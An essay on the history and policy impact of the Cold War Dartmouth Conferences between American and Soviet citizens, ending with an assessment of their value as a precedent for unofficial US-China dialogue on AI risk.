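# The Cold War Dartmouth Conferences as a model for unofficial US-China dialogue on AI

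## How the Dartmouth Conferences began and worked

The Dartmouth Conferences are a series of unofficial, off-the-record meetings between prominent citizens of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later of the United States and Russia. Norman Cousins, the editor of the magazine *Saturday Review* and a campaigner against nuclear weapons, launched them in 1960. The name comes from Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, which hosted the first meeting. Most later ones took place elsewhere, usually alternating between the two countries. (The college also hosted the 1956 summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, but the workshop and the conferences have nothing to do with each other.)

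Advocates of unofficial US-China talks on the dangers of advanced AI now cite the Dartmouth Conferences as a precedent. They often also cite the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together mainly scientists from many countries to discuss nuclear weapons and world affairs.

### The three tracks

Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means unofficial talks between influential private citizens of rival countries, meant to help manage the rivalry. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials take part in a personal capacity.

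The term "track two" is about twenty years younger than the conferences. It first appeared in print in Davidson and Montville's *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (1981), an article by a psychiatrist and a diplomat, who defined it as "unofficial, non-structured interaction". They assumed that appeals to goodwill and reasonableness could ease a conflict. Montville later made the definition more modest, as he recounts in *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006). In the later version, track two helps official relations but does not replace them. It explores possible solutions out of public view, without the bargaining of a formal negotiation, and tries to shift public opinion so that leaders can take risks for peace more safely.

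### The founding

In mid-1959 Cousins went to Moscow and proposed regular meetings of private citizens to the Soviet Peace Committee, which handled contacts with foreign peace movements. (Accounts differ on whether this was in May, June or July.) According to Philip Stewart's *Six Decades of US-Russia Citizen Dialogue* (2021), his audience liked his jokes but not his criticism of Soviet nuclear testing and human rights. The committee had never organised a meeting with Americans who were not pro-Soviet, so it passed the request up to the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. To general surprise, approval came back in October 1959. Alice Bobrysheva, who interpreted at the early conferences, was convinced that only the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could have arranged the approval. Stewart adds that the second conference met at a Crimean resort next door to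 Khrushchev's villa, which supports her view but does not prove it.

Sources disagree about who had the idea for the conferences. Cousins credited President Eisenhower. In *The Larger Legacy From Ike's Farewell* (1986), he wrote that he had made the proposal "at Eisenhower's suggestion", and he told an interviewer the same year that the president had asked him to go (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting). Graham's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to U.S.—Soviet Understanding* (1973) gives the same account. But a 1961 press report, quoted in Smoot's polemic *The Invisible Government* (1962), traced the conferences to a suggestion by Cousins. George Sherry, a long-serving conference interpreter, told Metta Spencer in *George Sherry (Dartmouth Group), 1992* that the idea was Cousins's and that Eisenhower "gave his blessing",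 and Stewart agrees. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Meeting with the Russians* (1994) instead credits Shepard Stone of the Ford Foundation, who telephoned his old classmate John Sloan Dickey, by then the president of the college.

The evidence does not settle whether the idea came from Eisenhower. Cousins, the only witness to both conversations, credited him, and people rarely disclaim credit for something they are proud of. But Cousins was writing a quarter of a century later, in an article praising Eisenhower, and the later accounts that agree with him may only be repeating him. The 1961 newspaper report is much closer to the events, although the paper could easily have missed a private word from the president. Both of the main versions have Cousins making the proposal in Moscow and Eisenhower approving of it before anyone met, which is probably more important to anyone thinking of copying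 the arrangement.

Cousins also recorded Eisenhower's view that diplomats took fixed positions early because each side feared that a conciliatory remark would look like weakness. Private citizens could explore the same questions without risk to either government. If they saw an opening, they could report it, and the diplomats could then start from a more advanced position.

The first conference ran from 29 October to 4 November 1960, though Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) gives the start as 28 October. The article reports that the organisers planned the conference in consultation with the State Department, as part of an existing US-Soviet exchange programme, and that the Ford Foundation paid for the American participants and the costs of the meeting. So even on the American side, the unofficial conference was not independent of government.

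### Who came, and who chose them

Ten Soviet delegates came to Hanover, led by the playwright Oleksandr Korniychuk. They included a composer, a film director, a radiologist, an economist, a historian and the general secretary of the Soviet Baptists' council. The American delegates were the former ambassador George Kennan, the economist Walt Rostow, the choreographer Agnes de Mille, the playwright Russel Crouse, the lawyer Grenville Clark, the former senator and businessman William Benton, and about ten others. Within months Rostow was working in the Kennedy White House and Kennan was ambassador to Yugoslavia.

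The mix of delegates was deliberate. Stewart writes that Cousins wanted people whose careers would break the Soviet stereotype of the imperialist West, and a choreographer could do some of that better than an arms-control specialist. Later American delegations included members of Congress, bankers such as David Rockefeller, former diplomats, scholars, journalists, and occasionally an artist such as the singer Marian Anderson or the playwright Arthur Miller.

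Cousins and Philip Mosely, a Columbia professor, headed the small group that organised the American side, and Cousins largely picked its delegates during the first decade. Later the sponsoring foundation and the leading participants chose them, an arrangement that Sherry called "sort of self-chosen". The Peace Committee organised the Soviet delegation, and every member needed permission to attend.

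Both sides agreed that everyone would take part as a private citizen. Stewart concedes that this meant little in the Soviet Union, where law and practice subordinated private life to the state. Several of the first Soviet delegates were deputies of the Supreme Soviet or of a Soviet republic's legislature, and the Soviet co-chairman in 1972 ran the state weather service. Sherry recalled no serving officials among the Americans, though this leaves out the members of Congress who attended. By today's definitions, the conferences were Track II for most of the Americans and closer to Track 1.5 for many of the Soviets.

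### Inside the meetings

The early conferences lasted about a week and included free time. Delegates ate and walked together, and played tennis at lunch. According to Stewart, the theory was that experienced people talking in private would come to see each other as human beings, and could then take up the hard questions. He admits that at first the two sides seemed to come from different worlds. Bobrysheva remembered this changing during a harsh argument over disarmament, when Clark stood up and spoke of American respect for the Soviet dead of the Second World War. Everyone rose in silence and then applauded, and the tone improved. She was fond of the conferences and wrote about them long afterwards, so her account is better evidence of how participants felt than of what the talks achieved.

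Under the off-the-record rule, participants could not tell outsiders who had said what. The rule also protected them. Harold Saunders, an American diplomat who joined in 1981, recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992* that the meetings could not be secret, but that in the early days nobody on either side was going to advertise having been there. The first conference ended with a short joint statement calling for another meeting, but Sherry says the participants gave up on joint communiqués after the first few sessions. In 1984 the organisers still kept the press out and issued no public statement, although Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the record* (1984) notes that the sponsor published the substance of the proceedings some time after each conference.

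Saunders said the dialogue "violently resists being an academic conference". Nobody read papers aloud, because people waiting to read a paper do not listen. One speaker from each side opened a subject with a statement of perhaps ten minutes, and after that nobody spoke for more than four or five. Soviet set speeches were a persistent problem, especially those of Yuri Zhukov, a *Pravda* commentator. By the early 1980s the participants customarily confined this "dumping", as they called it, to the first hour of a plenary.

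The agenda was broad from the start. The 1960 meeting covered arms control, economic development in poorer countries, the psychological foundations of peace, the structure of a lasting peace, and the citizen's role in foreign policy. Later conferences added trade, the Middle East, environmental protection and conflicts in the Third World. Americans also raised matters outside the agenda. In 1972, Graham reports, they kept pressing the Soviet delegates about the heavy fee Moscow was charging Jews who wanted to emigrate.

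The rule of privacy kept the discussions from the public but not from the two governments. American participants received official briefings before a number of the conferences, and in 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig suggested points for them to emphasise in Moscow. Each conference came to include meetings with officials of the host country. Afterwards both sides reported informally to their foreign ministries, and Soviet reports had gone to the upper levels of the bureaucracy since the first conference. James Voorhees, the conferences' historian, points out in *The Value of Dialogue Between Adversaries* (2015) that these links made the conferences a ready channel for governments that wanted to send a message or test an idea. He also says that Soviet participants could not stray far from official positions.

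### The turn towards policy

By the fifth conference, at Rye, New York, in January 1969, the organisers were openly trying to affect policy through their contacts with officials. This is hard to reconcile with Stewart's insistence that nobody ever expected the conferences to influence official policy directly, and that the hope was to shape the ideas around it. Some of the disagreement may be about the word "directly", since Eisenhower's scheme, as Cousins described it, already had citizens scouting ahead for negotiators, but the emphasis did change. Cousins had already carried messages between Khrushchev, Pope John XXIII and President Kennedy in 1962–63, a task that grew out of the third conference.

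The Rye meeting also ended a gap of four and a half years, the longest of the Cold War series. Soon afterwards, in 1970, the Kettering Foundation, an Ohio foundation that studies how democracy works, took main responsibility for the American side. In Moscow, the new Institute for US and Canadian Studies joined the Peace Committee as host. Its director, Georgy Arbatov, became a regular participant, as did Yevgeny Primakov, who led the Institute of Oriental Studies and later became Russia's prime minister.

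By then, Soviet delegations had far fewer composers and film directors and drew heavily on the policy institutes, whose staff followed American affairs professionally and had access to the leadership. This made the talks better informed and probably more useful to both governments, but moved them somewhat away from the original idea of a meeting between two societies. The Soviet delegations became more varied again only under Mikhail Gorbachev. Saunders recalled that Arbatov brought a journalist, a sociologist, a philosopher, a soldier and a businessman to the conference in Austin, Texas, in the late 1980s.

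### The task forces

Plenaries, held every year and a half to two years, could review the whole US-Soviet relationship but not examine any one part in depth. At the November 1981 plenary, participants asked what had happened to détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s. Saunders recalled that their answers concerned either the arms race or regional conflicts such as those in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan. For each of these two topics, the conference set up a task force, a small working group that met between plenaries.

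The Regional Conflicts Task Force began in 1982 under Saunders and Primakov. The Arms Control Task Force followed in April 1983 under Arbatov and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, and met fifteen times in ten years. Task forces on political relations, southern Africa and economic relations did not last as long, and the economic one met only once, in 1988.

The regional group lasted longest and did the most to change the method. Six or seven Americans met their Soviet counterparts every six months, with little turnover. Primakov told Saunders that "we will start the next meeting where this one left off", so that nobody had to listen to the old complaints again. Each discussion also had an underlying subject. When the group discussed the Arab-Israeli peace process, for example, it might also examine why Washington and Moscow could not cooperate on it, which led to the place of Israel in American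 politics and to antisemitism in Soviet policymaking. It is harder to establish what the task forces achieved than how they worked.

### Sustained dialogue

Saunders had been an assistant secretary of state and had helped draft the Camp David accords between Israel and Egypt. He came to think the regional task force had found a general method by accident. He called it sustained dialogue, in which the same people meet repeatedly and move through five stages.

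1. People on each side decide to engage. They have to be respected in their own communities and willing to talk to an adversary, and they agree on the ground rules.
2. They air their grievances, map the problems between them and decide which ones matter most.
3. They probe those problems for the fears, interests and habits underneath, until they can talk about what they might do together.
4. They build a scenario: the obstacles to change, the steps that might overcome them, who could take each step, and in what order.
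5. They work out how to put the scenario into practice, through their governments or through other groups.

Saunders did not treat the stages as a strict sequence, and a group could return to an earlier one when events upset the relationship.

Saunders and his Russian co-chair wrote up this method only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when they asked what to do next and wondered whether others could use their experience. They based it on what seemed to have worked in the Cold War meetings, which had not followed it as a plan. Saunders said that the group "almost never sat in a meeting and talked about process". Members of the task force first applied the method deliberately in March 1993, when they brought together people from the opposing sides of Tajikistan's civil war. A dialogue between Armenians and Azerbaijanis over Nagorno-Karabakh followed in 2001.

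The method has had at least one controlled test, in a very different setting. Isak Svensson and Karen Brounéus ran a randomised field trial of sustained dialogue in Ethiopia, published in 2013. The dialogue increased trust between people of different ethnic groups, but it also made ethnic identity more important to the participants and left them feeling more discriminated against. It had no significant effect on their behaviour in an experimental game.

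### After the Cold War

The seventeenth conference met in Leningrad in July 1990, and then the plenaries stopped for 24 years. The regional task force carried on and turned to conflicts inside the former Soviet Union. After the Russo-Georgian war of 2008, it went back to the US-Russian relationship.

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 led Washington to suspend most of the official bodies through which the two governments cooperated. Kettering proposed reviving the full conference, and each side obtained high-level support from its own government before the eighteenth conference met in Dayton, Ohio, that November. A participant in the March 2015 session wrote in the Anchorage Daily News (2015) that 23 Americans, including former officials, journalists and medical and religious leaders, met 20 Russians. Kettering paid for the American side. The numbered conferences had reached twenty-two by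 late 2016, but Defense One's *Breaking Down US-Russian Distrust With Time, Talk, and Meals* (2016) counted that autumn's session as the 146th meeting, a figure that presumably includes the task forces.

A well-documented session took place over Zoom in June 2021, a week before Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva. Linda Feldmann, a participant, wrote in *How US-Russian citizens' diplomacy caught fire* (2021) that the more fruitful work by then was among librarians, physicians, religious leaders and, most recently, firefighters.

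It is unclear whether the conferences have met since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Public accounts of a later session are hard to find, and so is any announcement that the series has ended. It is also unconfirmed whether the Kettering Foundation still sponsors talks with Russians. David Mathews, its president since 1981, announced his departure in August 2021, according to National Civic Review's *An Interview with Sharon Davies, President and CEO of the Kettering Foundation* (2023). Under his successor, Sharon Davies, the foundation adopted a strategic plan, *In Defense of Democracy*, that focuses on threats to democratic government but would not necessarily rule out such talks.

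## Did the conferences change policy?

People who took part in the Dartmouth Conferences generally believe the meetings changed policy, and some cite specific cases. Graham, writing in 1973 and relying heavily on Cousins, gave three. The third conference led directly to Cousins's work as a go-between for Khrushchev, Pope John XXIII and Kennedy. The sixth, at Kiev in 1971, led to the trade proposals at the 1972 Moscow summit. Soon after the seventh, Moscow eased the emigration fee that American delegates had complained about. In *The Value of Dialogue Between Adversaries*, Voorhees adds that in 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz used information from Dartmouth about Soviet attitudes to help improve relations. Saunders made the broadest claim, that such dialogues helped form the "new political thinking" behind Gorbachev's foreign policy.

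These are all claims about what a dialogue changed compared with what would have happened without it. A conference can discuss a decision shortly before a government makes it without influencing it. According to the publisher's summary of Voorhees's history, *Dialogue Sustained* (2002), the impact of the conferences "can never be measured precisely, but it was substantial". Without a precise measurement, "substantial" has to rest on the particular cases, which vary a lot in quality.

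### Trade and the emigration fee

The Kiev conference ended at eleven at night. An hour and a half later, as the Americans were boarding a bus to leave, their hosts asked the four trade specialists among them to fly to Moscow at once. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, talked with them for about four hours and asked them to tell President Nixon that he heartily agreed with the conference's recommendations for more trade.

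This is good evidence that the Soviet leadership followed the conference and saw it as a convenient way to reach Nixon, but much weaker evidence that the conference gave either government the idea. The premier probably already wanted more trade, since he sent for four people after midnight. Graham writes that the summit proposals "are recognized as having had their genesis" at Kiev, but he does not say who recognises this.

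The emigration claim is even weaker. It rests on a telephone call in which Cousins told the president of Dartmouth College that he was convinced Moscow was responding to the delegates and to a student vigil. But Senator Henry Jackson was already campaigning to deny the Soviet Union trade benefits over emigration, and Moscow had far more reason to worry about him.

### Andover and the Pope's appeal

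Cousins's mission is the best-documented case. The third conference opened at Andover, Massachusetts, on 21 October 1962. The next evening Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba and that the US Navy would intercept Soviet shipping. The Americans asked their Soviet guests whether they would feel safer flying home, but the guests chose to stay.

Cousins described what followed in *The Improbable Triumvirate*, a 1971 magazine memoir that he expanded into a book the next year. Felix Morlion, a Belgian priest who ran a university in Rome, came to Andover during the crisis. He thought each government might accept a proposal from the Pope that it would have to reject if it came from the other side. He telephoned the Vatican, and a few hours later he wanted to know whether both governments would accept an appeal to withdraw the military shipping and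 the blockade at the same time.

Cousins put the proposal to Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser. Kennedy welcomed the Pope's help but said the real issue was the missiles already in Cuba. A Soviet delegate telephoned Moscow and reported that Khrushchev found the proposal completely acceptable. The next day the Pope publicly appealed to the leaders to avoid a catastrophe, but did not mention ships or a blockade.

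Other accounts differ about who started this. According to Doino (2012), whose *Article Note* summarises archival research by the church historian Karim Schelkens, Kennedy contacted Cousins, who then contacted Morlion. The Tablet's *The quiet diplomacy of the Vatican* (2015) describes Kennedy approaching the Pope. Neither account mentions the conference, and if Kennedy did make the first move, Andover may only have been where Cousins was that week. Cousins also misremembered some dates. He twice put Kennedy's broadcast on the Sunday instead of the Monday. In his 1986 interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he remembered reaching home just before a Saturday deadline and hearing that Khrushchev had backed down, but Khrushchev announced this on the Sunday.

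The exchange probably did little to settle the crisis, whoever began it. The Pope's appeal left out the one concrete proposal that passed through Andover, and the two governments settled the missile dispute directly. The appeal may have mattered more. Khrushchev later told Cousins it had been "a real ray of light", and Doino reports that many historians think it gave him a way to retreat without humiliation.

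### The archbishop's release

Before the Soviet delegates went home, Morlion asked them whether Moscow would accept direct contacts with the Vatican, with Cousins as the messenger. They promised to find out. Soon afterwards the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, phoned Cousins to say that Moscow had approved the project and to suggest 14 December for a meeting with Khrushchev.

The conference fairly clearly contributed to this step. According to Cousins, Khrushchev said he had accepted a suggestion from several of the Andover delegates. Korniychuk, a friend of Khrushchev's who had led the first Soviet delegation, received Cousins in his hospital room and explained why Khrushchev now needed agreements with the West. He also helped Cousins get the interpreter he wanted, a man Cousins knew from the conferences. Cousins said in 1986 that the Vatican's request came to him partly because of the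 access he had gained through Dartmouth. Doino, summarizing the archival work, credits Morlion's approach to "Russian representatives" with getting Cousins his interview, which partly supports Cousins's account. But Morlion had known Cousins since March 1962, so the conference did not bring them together.

In Rome, Cardinal Augustin Bea asked Cousins to help the Pope win the release of Josyf Slipyj, the Ukrainian Catholic archbishop, who had been a Soviet prisoner for almost eighteen years. In Patriyarkhat's reprint of the memoir's second part, Khrushchev objects that the newspapers would print headlines about "Red Torture" and that relations with the Vatican would get worse. Cousins assured him that the Pope did not want the archbishop for propaganda, and Khrushchev said he would think about it. Early in 1963 Dobrynin called again to say that Slipyj was free.

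Cousins may not deserve all the credit for Slipyj's release, because a second channel was already in use. Time's *Roman Catholicism Kremlin Cooperation*, published within weeks of the release, credited Bea and another cardinal, Gustavo Testa. In late November, before Cousins left for Moscow, Testa had raised the case with two Russian Orthodox observers at the Vatican Council. They promised to do what they could and later told Bea that Slipyj would go free. The article does not mention Cousins, but this is weak evidence against his role, because the Vatican had insisted on total secrecy and warned him that everyone might have to disown the mission if it leaked.

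Schelkens's *From One Exile to Another* draws on the diaries of people at the Council and divides the credit for Slipyj's release. It describes the release as a personal favour from Khrushchev to the Pope. Cousins and the Dutch monsignor Johannes Willebrands arranged the promise Moscow wanted that there would be no publicity, and one of the two observers, the archpriest Vitali Borovoi, also helped. Independent archives confirm that Cousins played a real part, but they do not show that Slipyj would have stayed a prisoner without him. Khrushchev wanted better relations with this Pope, and Bea's people would have kept asking for Slipyj's release.

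### The speech and the test ban

Before the December trip, Kennedy met Cousins and gave him a message of his own for Khrushchev. It said that no American politician was keener than Kennedy to end Cold War hostility, and that a ban on nuclear testing would be a good place to start. At the end of his talk with Cousins, Khrushchev said that the two countries ought to conclude such a treaty "right away" and that he would accept reasonable inspection.

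A secret American record from early 1963 confirms the outline. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Dean Rusk recorded what Cousins had told him about the trip. Khrushchev had sent Cousins to see a man named Zhukov, probably the *Pravda* commentator who attended Dartmouth for years. Zhukov warned that "the Chairman has to have some results for his policy" or the Soviet attitude would change. He also complained that Washington had rejected an offer of three on-site inspections a year, after Kennedy's science adviser had led Moscow to think that two or three would be enough. Rusk described the trip as a Vatican mission. The editors cut the paragraphs on the Vatican, and the published text does not mention Dartmouth.

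The dispute over inspections then stalled the official talks. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Rusk and other officials asked Cousins to go back, and Kennedy briefed him for 80 minutes on 12 March. In April Cousins spent about six hours with Khrushchev at his Black Sea retreat. By Cousins's account, he made so little progress that he packed his briefcase and said he was going home to confess failure, and Khrushchev asked him to sit down. Khrushchev finally agreed to treat the dispute as an honest misunderstanding, but said Kennedy had to make the next move.

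Cousins told Kennedy he should give a speech offering the Soviet people an end to the Cold War, and on 1 June he sent a sixteen-page draft. According to the introduction to Kuznick's *Norman Cousins*, Sorensen wrote the speech, which included language from Cousins's draft. Kennedy delivered it at American University on 10 June 1963, and on 25 July negotiators in Moscow agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Cousins then organised the public campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

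Kennedy's speech may have improved the atmosphere for the Moscow talks, but it cannot have caused the decision to hold them, because in it he announced that he had already arranged them. Wittner is therefore probably overstating its role when he calls it the catalyst for the treaty. Nobody solved the inspection problem that had taken Cousins to the Black Sea. The treaty avoided it by leaving out underground tests, which were the hard ones to verify from a distance.

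Two credible witnesses support Cousins. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, thought the April meeting "helped to make history". Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, wrote that the State Department, left to itself, would never have proposed a speech like the one at American University. His remark is the closest thing here to an insider's judgement of what would have happened otherwise. It supports the view that the suggestion for the speech had to come from outside the State Department, but not necessarily from Cousins.

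Even if Cousins deserves most of the credit he gets, much less of it belongs to Dartmouth. Wittner and Kuznick both tell the whole story without mentioning the conferences. Allen Pietrobon, Cousins's biographer, argues in *Peacemaker in the Cold War* (2016) that Cousins was an early practitioner of what people now call Track II diplomacy, but he traces Cousins's standing with presidents to the editorials in *Saturday Review*. These historians are not entirely independent of one another. Kuznick supervised Pietrobon's dissertation, and Wittner reviewed the later biography for Citizens for Global Solutions, a world-federalist group on whose board he sits. Pietrobon says his research also took him to Russia, but the manuscript collections that Wittner lists in his review are American and German, so the evidence of what Khrushchev thought of Cousins still comes mostly from Cousins.

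Without Andover, Cousins probably would not have reached Khrushchev that winter, but the treaty probably would have come anyway, perhaps later. Kuznick himself quotes a letter to Kennedy, sent after the crisis and before Cousins arrived, in which Khrushchev already called for an end to all nuclear tests. Cousins also credited the missile crisis with the momentum that followed. On this reading, the conference supplied a messenger whom both leaders found useful when they already wanted roughly the same thing. It did so by luck, since the meeting happened to fall in the week of the missile crisis.

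### What the task forces achieved

The Arms Control Task Force's influence is harder to assess because it followed the official agenda so closely. Doty, Arbatov and their colleagues discussed nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons, missile defence and European security, mostly when governments were discussing them too. Defenders' favourite example dates from 1986, when Arbatov gave the task force copies of the Soviet proposals from the Reykjavik summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, which he had attended with the Soviet delegation. This showed remarkable trust for the time, but the US government had already received the proposals at the summit, so sharing them can only have informed Americans outside the government.

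Voorhees's claim about Shultz has a similar weakness. He does not identify the information or the decision it affected, and Shultz had other sources. In a declassified *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* (1984), Shultz passed on what the American ambassador to Moscow had just heard from Dobrynin. Dartmouth may well have added something to such reports, but it is hard to say how much.

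Saunders was more cautious about the Regional Conflicts Task Force. He told an interviewer for Russian Peace and Democracy that it is "very tough" to show an identifiable effect at a particular moment, and his best example supports this. The group took up Afghanistan in November 1986. Its members later visited Yuli Vorontsov, a senior official in the Soviet foreign ministry, who questioned them for about two hours on the strength of the Afghan resistance and what might happen if Soviet troops left. Shultz arrived in Moscow the next day to discuss the same subject. Saunders could not remember the year of the meeting, but he placed it a few months before Gorbachev's February 1988 announcement of the withdrawal. He could not say whether Vorontsov used anything he had heard.

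Soviet records make a large effect unlikely. In Politburo minutes from November 1986, the very month the task force started on Afghanistan, Gorbachev was already saying that the war should end within one or two years. The Americans could still have helped Vorontsov think about how to leave. Saunders admitted that their main argument, that the Soviet-backed government in Kabul had little support, turned out to be not entirely right. (It outlasted the Soviet Union.)

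Saunders had better evidence that people changed their minds. In 1981 the Soviet participants refused to believe that their invasion of Afghanistan had doomed the SALT II arms treaty in the US Senate. They thought President Carter had used the war as an excuse to escape the treaty. By 1983 or 1984, he recalled, Arbatov and his colleague Vitaly Zhurkin had accepted that American voters connected the invasion with the treaty. This is a specific change of mind in two named advisers to the Soviet leadership. But Zhurkin had been attending since about 1970, and a decade of dialogue had not taught him this. He may have learned it from watching American politics in the four years after the invasion.

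The same problem affects the larger claim about new political thinking. Saunders believed that nearly everyone who wrote the key articles and speeches between 1985 and 1988 had attended Dartmouth or a parallel dialogue. When asked, Arbatov said the conferences' most important product was the people whose minds had changed. But the Soviet institutes sent their most outward-looking specialists to meet Americans, and those specialists were the most likely to write such articles anyway. Saunders traced one central idea, "common security", to an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, in which Arbatov took part. He also did not think Alexander Yakovlev, perhaps the most important of Gorbachev's reforming advisers, had ever been to Dartmouth.

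At the Economic Relations Task Force's only meeting, American members helped with a Soviet law on joint ventures. This small contribution may be the conferences' clearest practical result.

### The Inter-Tajik Dialogue

Tajikistan provides a test of whether sustained dialogue works elsewhere. A civil war began there in 1992 between the government and an alliance of Islamist and democratic opponents. From March 1993, three Russians and three Americans from the regional task force met people from the two sides about every two months, with grants from two large American foundations. Talks under United Nations mediation opened in April 1994, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in June 1997. The dialogue continued after the agreement, and its participants also set up a public committee to hold discussions on local problems.

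The timing suggests that the Tajik dialogue could have contributed to the peace settlement, since it began a year before the official talks, whereas the Arms Control Task Force mostly ran alongside existing negotiations. But the UN, Russia and Iran were all pressing for a settlement, and the Taliban's capture of Kabul in 1996 gave both sides a new reason to want one. Independent evaluations of the dialogue are hard to find. Members of the later dialogue over Nagorno-Karabakh met twelve times up to 2007 and drew up a framework for a settlement, but neither government adopted it, and Azerbaijan later retook the territory by force. The simplest explanation for the difference is that sustained dialogue can help leaders reach a settlement only if they are already willing to settle.

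Research on unofficial dialogues in general is not much further along. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which funded many dialogues, commissioned a comparison of its own projects in 2015 because few studies had measured effects beyond the participants. It was particularly interested in "transfer", meaning how a change in the participants spreads to other groups or into policy. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) reviewed the evidence for USIP in *Track 2 Dialogues* and proposed a model of which form of dialogue suits which circumstances. For Dartmouth, there is decent evidence that participants learned something, patchy evidence of transfer, and very little evidence that any official acted differently as a result.

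### Interested witnesses and official control

Most of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. Cousins founded the conferences, Saunders and Stewart helped run them, and Voorhees worked with Saunders for several years. The Kettering Foundation, which sponsored the American side, co-published Voorhees's book. The meetings were private, so the testimony is hard to check, and declassified assessments of the conferences by either government are hard to find.

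The dates contradict at least one of the sponsor's claims. In 1984 Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, presenting the foundation's case, credited the talks with helping to keep communications open through the downing of an American spy plane over the Soviet Union, the Berlin crisis and the Vietnam War. The Soviet Union shot down the plane in May 1960, nearly six months before the first conference, although Cousins's preparations survived the incident. The long gap before the Rye conference also came while the United States was escalating the war in Vietnam.

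During the Cold War, critics worried more about manipulation. TRANSCEND's *A Pioneer of Track II Diplomacy* reports that many Westerners regarded the Soviet peace organisations as state-controlled and their non-communist partners as sympathisers. Dartmouth therefore needed Americans whom nobody could call soft on communism. Dan Smoot, an anti-communist broadcaster, still included the conferences in his 1962 attack on the American foreign-policy establishment. Smoot was a conspiracy theorist, but the worry about manipulation was reasonable. The Soviet press praised the appeal that Morlion had arranged from Andover, then presented it as proof that the Pope was turning against the West. The Vatican had Cousins complain to Khrushchev, who blamed his journalists.

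Voorhees answers that nobody should expect participants such as Zbigniew Brzezinski, later Carter's national security adviser, to go easy on Soviet misconduct. The Soviet delegates' closeness to the official line could even be an advantage. Primakov said that governments used the meetings to "test the water" for their ideas, and a delegate who speaks for his government is more useful for that than an independent one. This is a persuasive defence of Dartmouth as a channel for messages, but it fits less well with Saunders's claim that the meetings changed Soviet minds. That would require delegates who could think for themselves and carry unwelcome conclusions home. Both accounts may be true of different people at different times, and Saunders's seems more likely after Gorbachev came to power.

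The most obvious objection is that the rivalry got worse while the meetings continued. Two decades of conferences did not prevent the collapse of détente, and the revived series did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Stewart concedes in his own book that relations have deteriorated again and that the world is no safer, but he replies that nobody meant the conferences to steer policy directly. Voorhees similarly argues that only a naive person expects talk to dissolve differences, but that it can clarify them and uncover shared interests. A chapter in the National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) argues more generally that unofficial dialogue should be one level of a larger peace process alongside formal negotiation.

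These replies have some merit, and relations could have been worse without the meetings. But by their standard, almost no outcome could count against the conferences. Rose Gottemoeller, an American arms-control specialist, made a more modest claim in her 2004 review of *Dialogue Sustained*. She thought Dartmouth had, in fits and starts, helped the two sides "edge slowly toward greater understanding". The evidence supports this better than it supports most of the claims about policy.

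## The case for Cold War dialogues as a model for AI talks with China

People who call for unofficial AI talks with China usually cite Pugwash as the precedent. Published arguments that connect the Dartmouth Conferences with either AI or China are very hard to find. An audience member at a January 2025 event held by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, mentioned Dartmouth College, but the Brookings (2025) transcript suggests that the speaker meant the 1956 workshop on artificial intelligence.

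Pugwash comes up much more often. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a Noema article about the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), likens these meetings between leading Chinese and Western AI scientists to the Cold War conference that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, which was Pugwash.

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, chose precedents more carefully. They looked for events that brought together people from countries with a strained relationship and aimed to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. Their main case was Pugwash. The other two were the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research, and a series of workshops on AI ethics, begun in 2019, for people from Eastern and Western countries. Dartmouth is not among these or the cases they considered and left out, but they did not search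 systematically and may not have come across it. It would easily meet their criterion of a strained relationship but only partly meet the one about technology, because nuclear weapons were one subject among many.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, makes the fullest case for unofficial talks in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. It relies mainly on the Pugwash conferences, along with unofficial Israeli-Palestinian and US-Iranian meetings. ChinaTalk's May 2024 essay *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* draws its lessons from summits and official arms negotiations and does not discuss unofficial talks.

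The case for Dartmouth as a model for AI talks is mostly an inference from the argument about Pugwash. The inference is reasonable where the argument concerns features both series shared, such as privacy, repeated meetings and Soviet participants with access to their leaders. It is weaker where the argument depends on scientists knowing things that officials did not, because most of Dartmouth's delegates were not scientists.

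### How the talks are supposed to help

Founders Pledge has a stake in the case for these dialogues because it has made or advised on grants to several between the US and China, including $100,000 for the AI dialogue that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. But its account is more specific than the usual claims about building trust, and Founders Pledge acknowledges that it has only partly validated the seven mechanisms it describes.

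The case starts with the information that dialogue can provide. Two rivals that mean no harm can each arm out of fear, see the other's weapons as a threat and arm further, until both are less safe. Founders Pledge's example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which expanded after President Nixon had renounced such weapons. Ken Alibek, who defected from the programme, wrote that the Soviets had no doubt the Americans had a secret programme, even if Soviet spies could not find concrete evidence of one. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have reassured the Soviets. The example is awkward, though, because people who reason that way would probably not have believed visiting American biologists either.

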